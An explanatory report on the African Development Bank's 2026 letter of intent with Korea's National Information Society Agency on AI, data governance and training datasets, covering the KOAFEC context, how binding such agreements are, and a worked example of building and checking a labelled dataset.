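# The African Development Bank's letter of intent with Korea's National Information Society Agency on artificial intelligence

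## What was signed, by whom, and in what setting

On Wednesday 9 September 2026, the African Development Bank (the Bank) and South Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) signed a letter of intent on artificial intelligence (AI) and digital transformation in Africa. The Bank lends mainly to African governments, and NIA is the public body that supports the Korean government's digital policy. A letter of intent states that two parties mean to explore cooperation, normally without binding obligations or money. This one has an initial term of three years. Ousmane Fall, the Bank's Director of Industry and Trade Development, signed for the Bank, and Yoon-Seok Ko, a vice-president, for NIA. They signed the letter in Seoul, on the sidelines of a ministerial conference between Korea and African states.

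Neither side appears to have published the letter's text, and NIA does not appear to have issued its own statement. Almost everything known about the contents comes from the Bank's press release, which the news site allAfrica carries as *African Development Bank and Korea's National Information Society Agency Deepen Partnership* (2026). The release is a summary written for publicity, and the letter may well contain details the Bank left out, such as an exit clause or named contact points.

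### The areas of work and who does what

According to the Bank, the letter sets a framework for exploring joint initiatives in its regional member countries, the African states that belong to the Bank and can receive its support. The Bank lists data governance first, meaning the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share, use and store data, and on what terms. It then lists AI-ready datasets, meaning data cleaned, labelled, documented and licensed so that developers can train or test an AI system on it. The third item is digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems for functions such as identity, payments and data exchange that many separate services run on.

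The Bank and NIA will also explore training and technical assistance (expert advice and studies rather than construction loans) for public-sector managers and engineers. The stated purpose is to encourage the use of AI to improve public services, support innovation and promote entrepreneurship. The last and most tentative item is that the two "may" also look at opportunities in rolling out digital infrastructure.

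All of these are topics for discussion. In its release, the Bank names no country where work will start, no project, no budget, and no deadline other than the three-year term. As background, it cites its own estimate that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, but nothing suggests that the letter sets this figure as a target.

NIA contributes technical expertise. The Bank helps to identify what African countries want and to "mobilise financing", including through a trust fund that Korea pays for. In development finance, "mobilise" can refer to a bank's own loans, grants from a donor's fund or money from other lenders, and the Bank does not specify which it means beyond the trust fund. No African government signed the letter, so at this stage their priorities reach NIA through the Bank.

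The Bank cites NIA's experience in making digital policy and sharing knowledge with about 137 countries as evidence of the agency's expertise. It does not define sharing, which could include anything from a visit by a foreign delegation to a multi-year advisory project, so the number is a poor guide to how much hands-on work NIA has done abroad.

### Why 9 September

The signing date, Wednesday 9 September, is inferred from the conference dates. The Bank's release gives the day only as "Wednesday", and the conference ran from Tuesday 8 to Friday 11 September. allAfrica carried the release a week later, on Wednesday 16 September.

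Other releases from the same week support the same date. The Bank's English report on the opening of the conference, allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026* (2026), also says only "Wednesday", but the French version, allAfrica's *La KOAFEC 2026 place l'intelligence artificielle au coeur du partenariat de développement* (2026), gives the full date, 9 September 2026. The best support is a parallel three-year letter of intent that Fall signed with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a university. The Bank's release on that letter, also headed allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026* (2026), places the signing in Seoul on 9 September. It would be odd, though not impossible, for Fall to sign two such similar letters at the same conference on different days.

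One news report, *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA* (Whitehead, 2026), published by iAfrica, seems to disagree. Its headline places the signing "at KOAFEC Close", which, read literally, means Friday 11 September, the last day of the Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation (KOAFEC) conference.

Both accounts could be correct. Before the event, the Bank had announced in allAfrica's *8th Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation (Koafec) Ministerial Conference* that the conference would conclude with the adoption of a Joint Declaration. Delegates adopted the declaration on the 9th, according to a further release, allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026* (2026). "Close" may therefore refer to the end of the political business by Wednesday evening, although the programme had two days left. If Whitehead meant the Friday, the headline conflicts with the Bank's "Wednesday", and the Bank was present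 at the signing. The evidence favours 9 September, but this is an inference, because no source gives a numbered date for the NIA signing.

### The African Development Bank

The Bank is a multilateral development bank, a lender set up to finance development and owned jointly by African states and states from outside the continent, including Korea. It dates from 1964, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026).

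The name "African Development Bank" covers a group of three lenders, which Ecofin Agency, an African business news service, lists as the Bank itself, the African Development Fund and the Nigeria Trust Fund. Ecofin counts 54 regional member states. The African Development Fund is the group's concessional window, offering low-income countries easier terms than a commercial lender would. Donors finance it through periodic contributions. According to allAfrica's *2026 Annual Meetings*, 44 partners contributed to the latest round, in December 2025, including 24 African countries, 20 of which were contributing for the first time. Korea joined the Fund in 1980 and the Bank in 1982.

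INTERPOL, the international police organisation, put the group's financing at about $10 billion a year, most of it for government projects, when it announced its own cooperation with the Bank. Akinwumi Adesina was the Bank's president at the time, and Sidi Ould Tah succeeded him in September 2025.

The Bank contributes its contacts. It already deals with finance ministries across the continent and has staff in 44 African countries. A Korean agency whose work is mostly domestic would need years to build such contacts.

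### The National Information Society Agency

NIA began in 1987 as the National Computerization Agency, according to NIA's *History*. It became a technical support agency for e-government in 2001, and in 2009 it merged with the Korea Information Culture Center, which grew out of a 1984 training centre for information technology. NIA opened a centre to support the use of public data in 2013 and released a large amount of data for training AI in 2021. In 2023 it launched a centre to help take Korea's government digital platforms abroad, which is probably the part of its history most closely related to the letter with the Bank.

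The agency's present legal basis is Article 12 of Act No. 17344, a June 2020 law on what Korea calls the "intelligent information society". The law falls under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) and also covers data centres, data distribution, the digital divide and international cooperation. On its website, NIA describes itself as a statutory agency under that ministry. *National Information Society Agency (NIA)*, a profile by the ASEAN-ROK Fund, which supports cooperation between Korea and Southeast Asia, names a second parent ministry, the Ministry of Interior and Safety. The law and the agency's own description are better sources on which ministry mainly supervises it.

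The ASEAN-ROK profile lists advising on the national digitalisation plan and running information networks for public bodies among NIA's main duties. AI has since become central to its work. Digital Today, a Korean technology news outlet, reported that NIA had been designated an AI policy centre under the decree implementing Korea's AI Basic Act. Hwang Jong-seong, then NIA's president, promised support for AI adoption across 331 public institutions.

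NIA is large for an agency of its kind. Its 2024 budget was 686.9 billion won, roughly half a billion US dollars at that year's exchange rate, and Hwang planned to spend a quarter of it on AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIA Director Hwang Jong-seong*. Nothing indicates that any of NIA's budget is set aside for work under the letter.

Hwang has since left. Kim Hyungcheol took over as NIA's sixteenth president on 1 April 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National IT Industry Promotion Agency Welcomes President Kim Hyungcheol* (the headline names a different Korean agency, but the article is about NIA). So the letter does not carry the signature of NIA's head or the Bank's. Ould Tah was in Seoul that same day and signed a separate letter with Korea's finance minister on a Korea-Africa AI hub, according to allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch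 Joint Ai Hub* (2026). The NIA letter was signed a level or two lower, by the people who would presumably have to organise the work.

Ko is a natural choice because Ko's background matches the first two items on the Bank's list. The World Government Summit's speaker profile, *Yoon-Seok Ko*, describes a specialist in data and digital government who has been at NIA since 2003, led its data department and took charge of its "AI Open Data Project". Ko is a vice-president of the agency, but not necessarily its only one. The Asia Business Daily earlier reported that NIA had appointed another vice-president, Jang Kyungmi, for a term that ran until 1 October 2026.

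### An earlier attempt

The Bank and NIA had worked together before. In June 2021 they held a two-day online seminar at the Bank's request. Eunmo Koo reported on it at the time in *NIA, "Cooperating on Africa's Digital Transformation"*. About 50 people took part, including officials from the ICT ministries of the Bank's member countries and staff of private companies. NIA presented Korea's public data policies, and participants debated whether African countries could use the 150 types of AI training data that NIA had built in Korea. Two Korean cloud companies, Naver Cloud and NHN, presented their work on moving public services to the cloud.

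The Bank also proposed joint research with NIA on building cloud data centres in Africa, to begin in the second half of 2021. It is unclear whether that research happened, and the Bank mentions neither it nor the seminar in its 2026 release. Much of the 2026 agenda was already under discussion in 2021, including public data, training data, advice from NIA and funding from the Bank.

Moon Yong-sik, NIA's president in 2021, spoke openly of wanting to help Korean technology companies enter African markets as well as to help close the global digital divide. Korean companies do not appear in the Bank's summary of the 2026 letter, but the interest probably remains, since NIA now has a centre for taking Korean government platforms overseas.

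### KOAFEC, a conference and a fund

People use the name KOAFEC for both a partnership that holds ministerial conferences and a trust fund. The Bank's release switches between the two meanings.

The Bank, Korea's finance ministry and the Export-Import Bank of Korea, a state lender, founded the partnership in 2006, according to the South African broadcaster Channel Africa. The first ministerial conference met in Seoul that April. The fund followed in 2007, when the Korean government and the Bank signed a technical cooperation agreement for a $5 million grant, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The grant was "untied", meaning that the recipient did not have to spend it on the donor's goods and services.

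The KOAFEC partnership began in 2006 and the KOAFEC Trust Fund in 2007. The Bank's release about KAIST gives the 2007 date for the fund, but its release about NIA says KOAFEC started in 2006 as "a trust fund financed exclusively by Korea". Korea pays into the fund and the Bank manages it. Part of the money has gone to technical assistance and to project preparation, the studies and designs that a lender needs before it can approve an investment. When the Bank writes of mobilising finance "through KOAFEC", it means the fund.

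The September 2026 gathering was the partnership's eighth ministerial conference and marked its twentieth anniversary. Its theme was "Harnessing AI and Digital Infrastructure for Africa's Transformation". About 800 people attended, including representatives of 45 African countries, many of them finance or digital affairs ministers. DevelopmentAid's *2026 KOAFEC Ministerial Conference* lists the venue as the Grand Walkerhill hotel in Seoul.

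Korea's prime minister, Han Seong-sook, opened the meeting, and its finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, presented Korea's offer, a roadmap with three priorities: AI infrastructure, AI applications in productive sectors, and digital skills. The roadmap centred on a "K-AI Package" that combines data centres, energy supply, connectivity and applications in fields such as farming and health. Korea also announced a training institute in Tanzania for advanced technologies and cloud-computing vouchers for African start-ups. Koo promised to follow each country's priorities, and Korea said that countries taking its help could also work with other partners.

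African delegates welcomed this and talked about what their countries lacked. Milagrosa Obono Angüe, a deputy finance minister of Equatorial Guinea, complained that 80 percent of Africa's data is stored abroad and that the continent pays a lot for it. Ould Tah said Africa has under 2 percent of the world's data-centre capacity.

Alongside the Joint Declaration, ministers adopted an Action Plan for 2027 and 2028 with thirteen initiatives. The initiatives include computing credits for African AI start-ups, a smart-city platform in Kigali and a programme to develop AI talent in The Gambia. The plan is separate from the NIA letter, though the Bank mentions it at the end of its release on the letter. The Bank's summary of the plan on allAfrica does not name NIA as a partner in any of these projects.

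## What the letter commits the two sides to

The letter almost certainly obliges neither the Bank nor NIA to spend money or start a project. The Bank does not say so in its release, but it did say so about a similar letter of intent that it exchanged with the carmaker Hyundai in Seoul one day earlier. That letter is "non-binding and creates no financial commitment for either institution", according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Hyundai Motor Group Exchange Letter of Intent* (2026). Any project under the Hyundai letter would still have to pass the Bank's standard checks on eligibility, due diligence and approval.

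The comparison with the Hyundai letter is imperfect, because Hyundai is a private company that could profit from projects the Bank finances, which gave the Bank an extra reason to publish a disclaimer. But the Hyundai letter also had more senior backing, since the Bank's chief economist, Kevin Urama, stood in for its president at the meeting. A letter signed by a department director would probably not commit the Bank to more.

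### From a letter of intent to a loan

Whether a document is binding depends on its wording and what the signatories intended, not on its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that even the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain. In development finance, though, the usual titles are a fair guide to how far an idea has progressed.

A letter of intent comes early in a partnership, and any binding terms usually cover side matters such as confidentiality. Because the letter commits no money, a department head can often sign it without the board's approval. If neither side acts, the letter expires and no promise has been broken.

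A memorandum of understanding usually gives more detail than a letter of intent about how two institutions will work together, such as how they will share information or choose projects. The distinction between the two is often unclear. A memorandum is rarely more binding, and either can lapse without consequences.

Funding comes through a grant agreement, in which the donor promises a set sum for stated purposes and the recipient accepts conditions on spending and reporting. Korea and the Bank signed one at the previous KOAFEC conference, in Busan in 2023. It provided $28.6 million, with $4.6 million due that year and $24 million over the next two, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *African Development Bank Group, Korea sign $28.6 million in grant agreements*. A government needs authority from its own budget process before promising a grant. If the recipient does nothing, the donor can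 usually cancel the grant or reclaim the money.

A loan agreement is the strongest commitment, because the borrower has to repay. Bank staff appraise the project, the Bank's board of directors normally has to approve it, and the borrowing government signs. In many countries parliament must also ratify the loan before the Bank pays out any money. If the project then stalls, the government may owe fees on money it has not drawn, and the Bank can cancel the balance. NIA is not a lender, so its letter could lead to a loan only if an African government asked for one and signed its own agreement.

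The NIA letter seems to belong at the bottom of this scale, because the Bank describes it with words like "exploring", "potential" and "may". A few meetings would be enough to fulfil commitments worded that way.

The Bank uses firmer language for the division of labour, saying that each side "will" do its part, but it gives no quantities or dates. One NIA adviser spending a week in one capital would satisfy these promises. The Bank also calls the letter an "agreement", which sounds stronger, but it uses the same word for its letter with KAIST. The word "initial" before the three-year term suggests only that both sides have thought about renewing it.

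Ministers at the same conference used stronger language than the letter does. In the Joint Declaration, Korea and the African states "committed" to supporting modular data centres and AI models that reflect African languages, allAfrica reports. Their Action Plan also names projects in specific countries, such as an urban digital governance project in Kenya and a Digital Water Academy in Egypt. These projects are still some way from having budgets, but they are more specific than anything in the NIA letter.

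### Six agreements in two days

The Bank signed or exchanged at least six cooperation documents in Seoul on 8 and 9 September. Five are letters of intent, and the sixth, with the Export-Import Bank of Korea, is a memorandum of understanding. One of the letters concerns both the KOAFEC Trust Fund and the Economic Development Cooperation Fund (EDCF), the Korean government's main source of concessional loans.

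| Partner | Who signed | Term | Subject | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIA | Ousmane Fall (Bank director); Yoon-Seok Ko (NIA vice-president) | Three years, "initial" | Data governance, datasets, DPI, training | No sum; the Bank to help raise finance |
| KAIST | Fall; Seung Hun Han (dean of a KAIST graduate school) | Three years | Research on AI policy and datasets, advice, training | No sum |
| Korea's finance ministry, on the funds | Sidi Ould Tah (Bank president); Koo Yun-cheol (minister) | Not stated | A stronger KOAFEC Trust Fund; EDCF support for infrastructure | No new sum |
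| Korea's finance ministry, on the AI hub | Ould Tah; Koo | Not stated; progress review over two years | A Korea-Africa AI hub, probably in Korea | Korean public and private institutions to pay; no sum |
| Export-Import Bank of Korea | Ould Tah; Hwang Ki-yeon (its president) | Five years | Co-financing of projects | No sum; loans, guarantees and equity possible |
| Hyundai | Exchanged at a meeting of Urama and Jaehoon Chang (Hyundai vice chair) | Not stated | Clean energy, transport, manufacturing, training | No financial commitment |

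None of the documents in the table has a published amount, including those the Bank's president signed. The letter on the two funds "paves the way" to strengthen the trust fund, according to allAfrica's *Africa-Korea* (2026), and the two sides intend to use the EDCF for infrastructure projects that could attract other investors.

The signatories matter more here than the wording. Koo runs Korea's finance ministry and Hwang runs a state lender, so both could later fund what they signed. Fall and Ko, who signed the NIA letter, could not, at least not alone, so money for anything large under that letter would have to come through people who did not sign it.

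The memorandum with the Export-Import Bank is probably the most practical of the six. It replaces a 2005 framework and commits the two lenders to identify, assess and develop projects to finance jointly. allAfrica reports that AI and the infrastructure it needs are among the listed sectors. Ould Tah spoke of turning the text into a portfolio of projects, with Korean private money and technology. Hwang was more direct about the Korean interest and spoke of supporting Korean companies' expansion overseas (Lee, 2026, *Korea Eximbank taps Africa's AI, minerals, infrastructure markets*). The two aims are compatible, but an African ministry that wants the Export-Import Bank's money should probably expect it to look for a role for Korean suppliers.

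The AI hub is the most ambitious plan. According to allAfrica, the Bank and the Korean government want it to bring together governments, financial institutions, universities and businesses over the long term, and the letter also supports building AI into projects the Bank finances. NIA and KAIST seem well suited to join the hub, but the Bank has not said whether their work will run through it.

### Where the NIA and KAIST letters overlap

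NIA and KAIST have agreed to explore much of the same work. Both letters cover AI datasets, expert advice and training for public officials. The trainees are also similar. The Bank wants NIA's help training public-sector managers and engineers, and in its release on the KAIST letter it praises KAIST's record of training public-sector executives and engineers, as allAfrica reports.

Only the NIA letter mentions data governance and digital public infrastructure, which fits an agency that helps run government systems. Research and development appears only in the KAIST letter, whose training is also open to African researchers. The KAIST letter also provides for technical workshops and policy dialogues.

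A sensible split would give KAIST the studies and NIA the practical advice. If a health ministry wanted a dataset for training a diagnostic tool, KAIST could study which records would be useful and what rules other countries apply to them. NIA, which has built training data for the Korean government, could then advise on collecting, labelling and licensing the records. Nothing published shows that the Bank has divided the work this way. Fall, who signed both letters, is well placed to do so. Without a split, KAIST and NIA could both offer the same ministry much the same course.

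### What became of earlier agreements

The Bank has made similar arrangements with Korean institutions before, and the results are hard to trace. After an online seminar with the Bank in June 2021, NIA's president said the two institutions had "laid the foundation" for a close relationship, Koo reported. The Bank planned to invest in digital projects in which Korean companies would take part and provide technical support. Five years later, in a release carried by allAfrica, the Bank described its letter with NIA as "laying the groundwork" for an expanded partnership.

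The near-identical language is weak evidence that the first round led to little joint work. The two sides could have completed their proposed study on cloud data centres without publishing it, and press officers use phrases like these regardless of what came before.

The Busan conference of 2023 is a better test because the Bank signed two very different agreements there on the same day. One was the $28.6 million grant agreement. The other was with Statistics Korea, the national statistics agency, and the Bank's announcement gave no sum for it. The Bank and the agency agreed to share new data sources and methods, including big data, and to help African countries produce better statistics. Like the NIA letter, the agreement listed areas for "possible cooperation", but it was more specific in naming an existing Bank system, the Africa Information Highway, a network of open data platforms that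 links all African countries.

Korea has probably paid most of the money it promised in Busan under the grant agreement. Its total contributions to the KOAFEC Trust Fund were $108 million at the end of 2022, according to The Guardian (Nigeria), and $132.82 million at the end of May 2026, according to the Bank. The increase of about $25 million is close to the amount promised, though it is not certain that all of that money was meant for this fund. Outsiders have little to check when an agreement sets no sum or schedule. There is no comparable figure for the Statistics Korea agreement, and its results are unknown.

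The Bank has a memorandum with the KDI School of Public Policy and Management, a Korean graduate school. The two launched their partnership in 2014 and renewed it in November 2025, according to Africa Interviews' *AfDB Renews Strategic Partnership with Korea to Deepen Knowledge Exchange, Development*. Under it, Bank staff learn about Korea's development and the school's students can take internships at the Bank. Neither side said how many people had taken part, so the renewal shows that both wanted to continue but reveals little about what they achieved.

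The KDI arrangement is also much easier to keep going than NIA's would be. It involves only the Bank's staff and the school's students, and doesn't require a request from an African government or a lender's approval of a project. Jacques Edjangue, the Bank's vice-president for personnel, signed the renewal. He also visited KAIST on that trip, ten months before the Bank and KAIST signed their letter. The visit may have helped to prepare the letter, though no source links the two.

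### What the Bank's evaluators have found

In December 2020, the Bank's independent evaluation unit, IDEV, completed a study of the Bank's partnerships from 2008 to 2019. It covered 75 active partnerships, 30 of them trust funds, and the operations they paid for. The Bank's *IDEV Annual Report 2021* summarises the results.

Some of the findings favour Korea. Trust funds strengthened the Bank's lending and supported new initiatives, and larger, better-resourced and better-managed funds produced better results. The KOAFEC Trust Fund is the Bank's largest active fund from a single donor country. Partnerships also tended to do better when they were housed in the part of the Bank responsible for their subject.

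It is not clear that the NIA letter passes this last test. Fall directs industry and trade development. When the Bank held talks in October 2026 on a separate AI programme with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), one of its delegation's two leaders came from its ICT Operations Division, according to UNDP (2026). The Bank has not said whether that division will work with NIA.

The evaluators also found that the Bank had too many separate funds, planned poorly and communicated too little with its partners. Reporting was inadequate and projects ran late. Staff complained that trust fund money had become harder to get, and the number of projects it financed had fallen. The Bank was managing 46 funds in 2021. In October that year its board approved a new Trust Fund Policy that drew on the evaluators' findings. The policy raised the financial thresholds for funds, to discourage small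 ones, and favoured placing funds in the relevant departments.

These findings concern partnerships that were already active, so a letter that led to nothing would probably not have been in the sample. The evaluation therefore does not show how often letters of intent fail, and the failure rate could be much higher than a reader would guess from its findings.

An older study, *Trust Fund Management at the African Development Bank* (African Development Bank, 2013), helps explain why small technical projects struggle inside the Bank. It was a quick review of the procedures of 28 trust funds. The evaluators analysed payment data, interviewed the Bank's own fund and project managers, and compared the Bank with other development banks. They did not interview donor agencies or recipient countries, or try to measure the funds' effect on development.

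Donors had complained that the funds paid out too slowly, but the evaluators mostly disagreed. They calculated that in 2011 the disbursement rate, roughly the share of available money that a fund pays out in a year, was 40 percent for single-donor funds and 31 percent for thematic funds. The rate for the Bank's ordinary investment loans was only 15 to 18 percent, although advice and studies should move faster than construction. The evaluators attributed the funds' poor reputation partly to expectations that were too ambitious from the start.

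They were more worried about staff time. Trust-funded activities take a lot of work for their size, but project managers received no extra resources for them and tended to treat them as less important than loans. Many donors also took longer than the three weeks allowed to answer a proposal. Much may have changed since 2013, but it is easy to see why a manager might put loans ahead of NIA's work, since a course for civil servants takes weeks to organise and adds almost nothing to the Bank's lending.

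The Asian Development Bank has similar weaknesses. Its *Independent evaluation calls for stronger oversight of ADB trust funds* reports that the bank's trust funds and other co-financing from 2015 to 2024 were valuable, especially in supporting innovation and climate work, but had gaps in coordination and monitoring. *The UK’s support to the African Development Bank Group*, a review by Britain's aid watchdog, ICAI, found that Britain's work with the African Development Bank was good value for money but that the two could cooperate more on the ground.

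### A cheap signal or a first step

On a cynical reading, organizations sign letters like this one because conference organizers need results to announce, signing takes little effort, and nobody suffers if nothing follows. Six documents in two days with no published sum fit that reading well. So does the overlap between the roles of NIA and KAIST, because partners who expected to start soon would presumably have settled who does what.

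The best defence of the letter is that a firmer agreement was not possible. No African government is known to have asked for NIA's help under it, so there was no project to appraise or borrower to bind. Managers can also use the letter to justify assigning staff and approving travel. This probably matters more for NIA than for the Bank, which routinely works in Africa.

NIA and the Bank probably did not need a letter to talk, since they held their 2021 seminar years before signing this one. A Hyundai delegation also met Bank officials in Morocco in May 2026 to learn how the Bank evaluates projects, four months before the two exchanged their letter. The NIA letter is therefore useful mainly if it has led someone on each side to set aside working time and a budget, and neither institution has announced that it has.

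By early December 2026, there was no public sign of any work under the NIA letter, such as a chosen country, a workshop or a study. Three months is too short a time to conclude much from this, and early work such as drafting a plan or consulting ministries rarely makes the news. The Bank's programme with UNDP, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, gives some idea of a normal pace. The partners launched it in February 2026, and eight months later, from 5 to 7 October, a UNDP team visited the Bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery", as UNDP put it. At that pace, a comparable visit under the NIA letter would come in about May 2027.

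## Data governance and datasets for training AI

In a release carried by allAfrica, the Bank refers to "the creation of AI-ready datasets", which suggests that the Bank and NIA have new datasets in mind, not only copies of Korean ones. Building a dataset is mostly legal work, fieldwork and paperwork.

### How to build one dataset

Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a phone app that tells maize farmers whether a leaf is diseased, and plans to train it on 1,000 photographs.

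The ministry should first decide what farmers will use the app's answers for. If local shops sell only one fungicide, the app has to recognise the diseases that fungicide treats, and labelling thirty others would waste money. Many data projects skip this step and publish whatever was easy to collect. Dongyub Baek, a manager at NIA, has called this "window dressing" and wants agencies to release data that meets users' real needs, according to GovInsider's *South Korea leverages open government data for AI development*.

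Next, the ministry needs a legal basis for using the data. The farmer's name, phone number and field coordinates are personal data, though a picture of a leaf is not. If farmers sent in photographs to claim a subsidy, the ministry is not automatically allowed to train an AI system on them. Korea has the same difficulty. Its privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), explained that an organisation needs a further legal basis or separate consent to use personal information beyond the original purpose. Developers complained, and on 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment with special provisions for AI.

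Signed consent is not always valid. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. One of the court's reasons was that the payment had tainted their consent.

Data collection fails when the training photographs do not resemble those farmers will send to the app. Farmers will use cheap phones in bad light, with soil and fingers in the frame. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained a model on pictures of single leaves against plain backgrounds. It correctly identified the crop and disease in 99 percent of similar pictures, but in only about 31 percent of those taken under other conditions.

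Cleaning means removing blurred and duplicate pictures and checking that each file matches its record. Duplicates can inflate test scores, because an app trained on one picture of a leaf and tested on another of the same leaf can score well by memorizing it. "Garbage in, Garbage out" is the opening line of the *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan AISI, a government institute for AI safety.

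### What agreement between labellers shows

Two people then label every photograph "diseased" or "healthy" without consulting each other. Suppose they agree on 900 of the 1,000. Some of that agreement is luck. If each labeller calls half the leaves diseased, two people guessing at those rates would still agree 50 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

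kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

The two labellers achieved 80 percent of the possible agreement beyond what chance would produce. A score of 0.8 lies on the boundary between "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and called arbitrary. This level of agreement is decent evidence that the instructions were clear and that both people applied them similarly.

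The kappa figure does not show that the labels are right. Both labellers could mistake a lack of nitrogen for a fungus, and their shared error would raise kappa. The figure also does not show which farms the photographs came from, or whether the 100 disputed leaves all show the same early stage of disease, which is the stage a farmer most needs to catch.

Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose instead that each labeller marks only 50 leaves as diseased, and that they never choose the same leaf. They still agree that the leaves in the other 900 photographs are healthy. But two people who each marked 5 percent of the leaves as diseased at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A ministry told only that the labellers agreed 90 percent of the time could not tell this dataset from the good one.

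A plant pathologist should therefore look at the 100 disputed photographs and a random sample of the other 900. It is better to start early, since a mistake in the labelling instructions is much easier to correct after 50 photographs than after 1,000. In *Audit Inspection Method for Data Quality of Generative AI Information System*, Song, Jang and colleagues (2024) propose checkpoints for each stage of building training data and would have auditors examine the procedures and results as well as the files.

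Documentation records where and when people took the photographs, what instructions the labellers received, and what is missing. Without it, a developer in a neighbouring country cannot judge whether the data suits farms there. A licence sets out who may use the data and whether they may sell products trained on it. Careful companies avoid data that has no licence, and the ministry cannot withdraw a licence that is too broad once copies of the data have spread.

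Someone also has to host the files and control access to any sensitive ones. Upkeep is the easiest step to forget, because a project budget usually ends when the dataset is delivered. After that, nobody has the job of adding data on new diseases or correcting the wrong labels that users report.

### NIA's AI Hub

NIA has run this process on a very large scale through AI Hub, Korea's national platform for training data, which it operates with the Ministry of Science and ICT. According to the OECD's *AI Hub* (2026), the platform has offered datasets since 2017 in fields including health care, transport, farming, education and law. Users can download files or connect through software, but they must use restricted data in a secure "Safe Zone".

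Companies do most of the work of building the datasets. The government publishes a call for bids, and firms apply, often as consortia. For a 2023 round, B2N, PCN, Saltlux and Timbel worked together on datasets that included webtoons and images of cracks in buildings. B2N managed quality, according to Asia Economy's *Bituen Completes Quality Inspection of AI Training Data*.

A more recent call, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(2차) 공고* (2026), covers data for Korea's project to develop its own large AI models. It sets separate requirements for each dataset and criteria for selecting bidders, and it carries the names of the minister and the heads of NIA and Korea's data industry agency. Kang (2026), in *독자 AI 모델에 87억 규모 '교재' 투입…문제·전공책에 강의영상까지*, puts the cost of this shared data at 8.7 billion won, split equally between two rounds.

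Outside bodies check the results. VentureSquare's *Alchera Performs Quality Verification of Large-Scale AI Training Data* reports that the company Alchera has tested datasets for "semantic accuracy", or whether their labels are true, for five consecutive years, and most recently planned to cover 31 datasets. A correctly formatted file can still be semantically inaccurate, for example if a healthy leaf is labeled as diseased.

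NIA and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, also checked data from five teams competing in the national model project before releasing it in August 2026. The teams had built the data with public money and agreed to hand it over. *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* (Choi, 2026) reports that NIA and TTA tested its quality, looked for personal information and harmful content, and removed items with restrictive licences. They then put 29 datasets on AI Hub, with about 35 million items in all.

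The Korean government spent 15 billion won building the 29 AI training datasets from the independent AI foundation model project, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026). That is about half a billion won per dataset, but the average is not very informative because one team's text makes up roughly two-thirds of the total volume. For the same reason, the number of datasets on AI Hub is a poor measure of what it offers.

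### What Korea's auditors found

On 12 August 2026, four weeks before NIA signed its letter with the Bank, Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection published a critical report on the country's AI training-data programmes. The science ministry spent more than 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on 908 datasets between 2017 and 2024, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). That averages about $1.2 million per dataset.

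The auditors found that government bodies had paid for overlapping work. For example, the privacy regulator had built a set of 1,000 images of people's mouths, all similar in content to part of a ministry dataset. The auditors also found that labelling errors and mismatched files made some public datasets difficult or impossible for developers to use for training. They told the ministry to coordinate projects before they start and to set common quality standards, and they told NIA to look after finished datasets better.

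The Korean lawmaker Hong Seok-jun had made similar complaints five years earlier. Hong said that many datasets had not been updated for two or three years and that start-ups found them practically unusable, according to Asia Economy's *Hong Seok-jun "Poor Operation of Data Dam"* (2021). Some labellers were short-term workers with one or two hours of training. Hong also wanted NIA and other agencies to coordinate better. As a politician attacking a government programme, Hong is not a neutral source, but the auditors' findings on coordination and upkeep make these criticisms more credible.

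NIA does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit, but it had started work on some of the same problems before the audit report came out. In April 2026, NIA and the ministry began the first full survey of training data held across the Korean government, DigitalToday reported. They plan to choose 100 promising datasets, improve their quality, remove identifying details and offer them through an upgraded AI Hub. Alchera has also worked on an "upcycling" project for AI Hub, which presumably means improving older datasets.

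There is less evidence about how much the datasets are used than about what they cost. GovInsider gives the example of TTCare, an app that checks pets for signs of eye and skin disease. Its makers trained it on about a million pieces of data, half of them from AI Hub. This shows that a company can build a product with the platform's data, but with 908 datasets, a few successes would be likely even if developers ignored most of them. Download counts would not show how many datasets are put to use either, because people also download data that they then find useless.

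*Enabling Data-Driven Innovation*, a World Bank note on Korea's data policies by Khoury, Ko and colleagues, also acknowledges remaining problems with collecting and using data, and with moving from a government-led policy to one that suits the market, according to an abstract in The Living Library. One co-author, Yoon-seok Ko, is very probably the NIA vice-president who signed the letter with the African Development Bank. If so, African officials could reasonably ask for a frank account of what went wrong.

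### Could Korean datasets serve Africa?

Officials raised this at the Bank's 2021 seminar with NIA. The first obstacle for African start-ups is access to Korean data. GovInsider describes the TTCare data as open to any Korean citizen, and Choi reports that the August 2026 release is free to domestic companies, researchers and students, so an African start-up would probably need a special arrangement. This may be possible, because NIA's previous president announced a programme with the World Bank to offer training data, computing power and expert training abroad.

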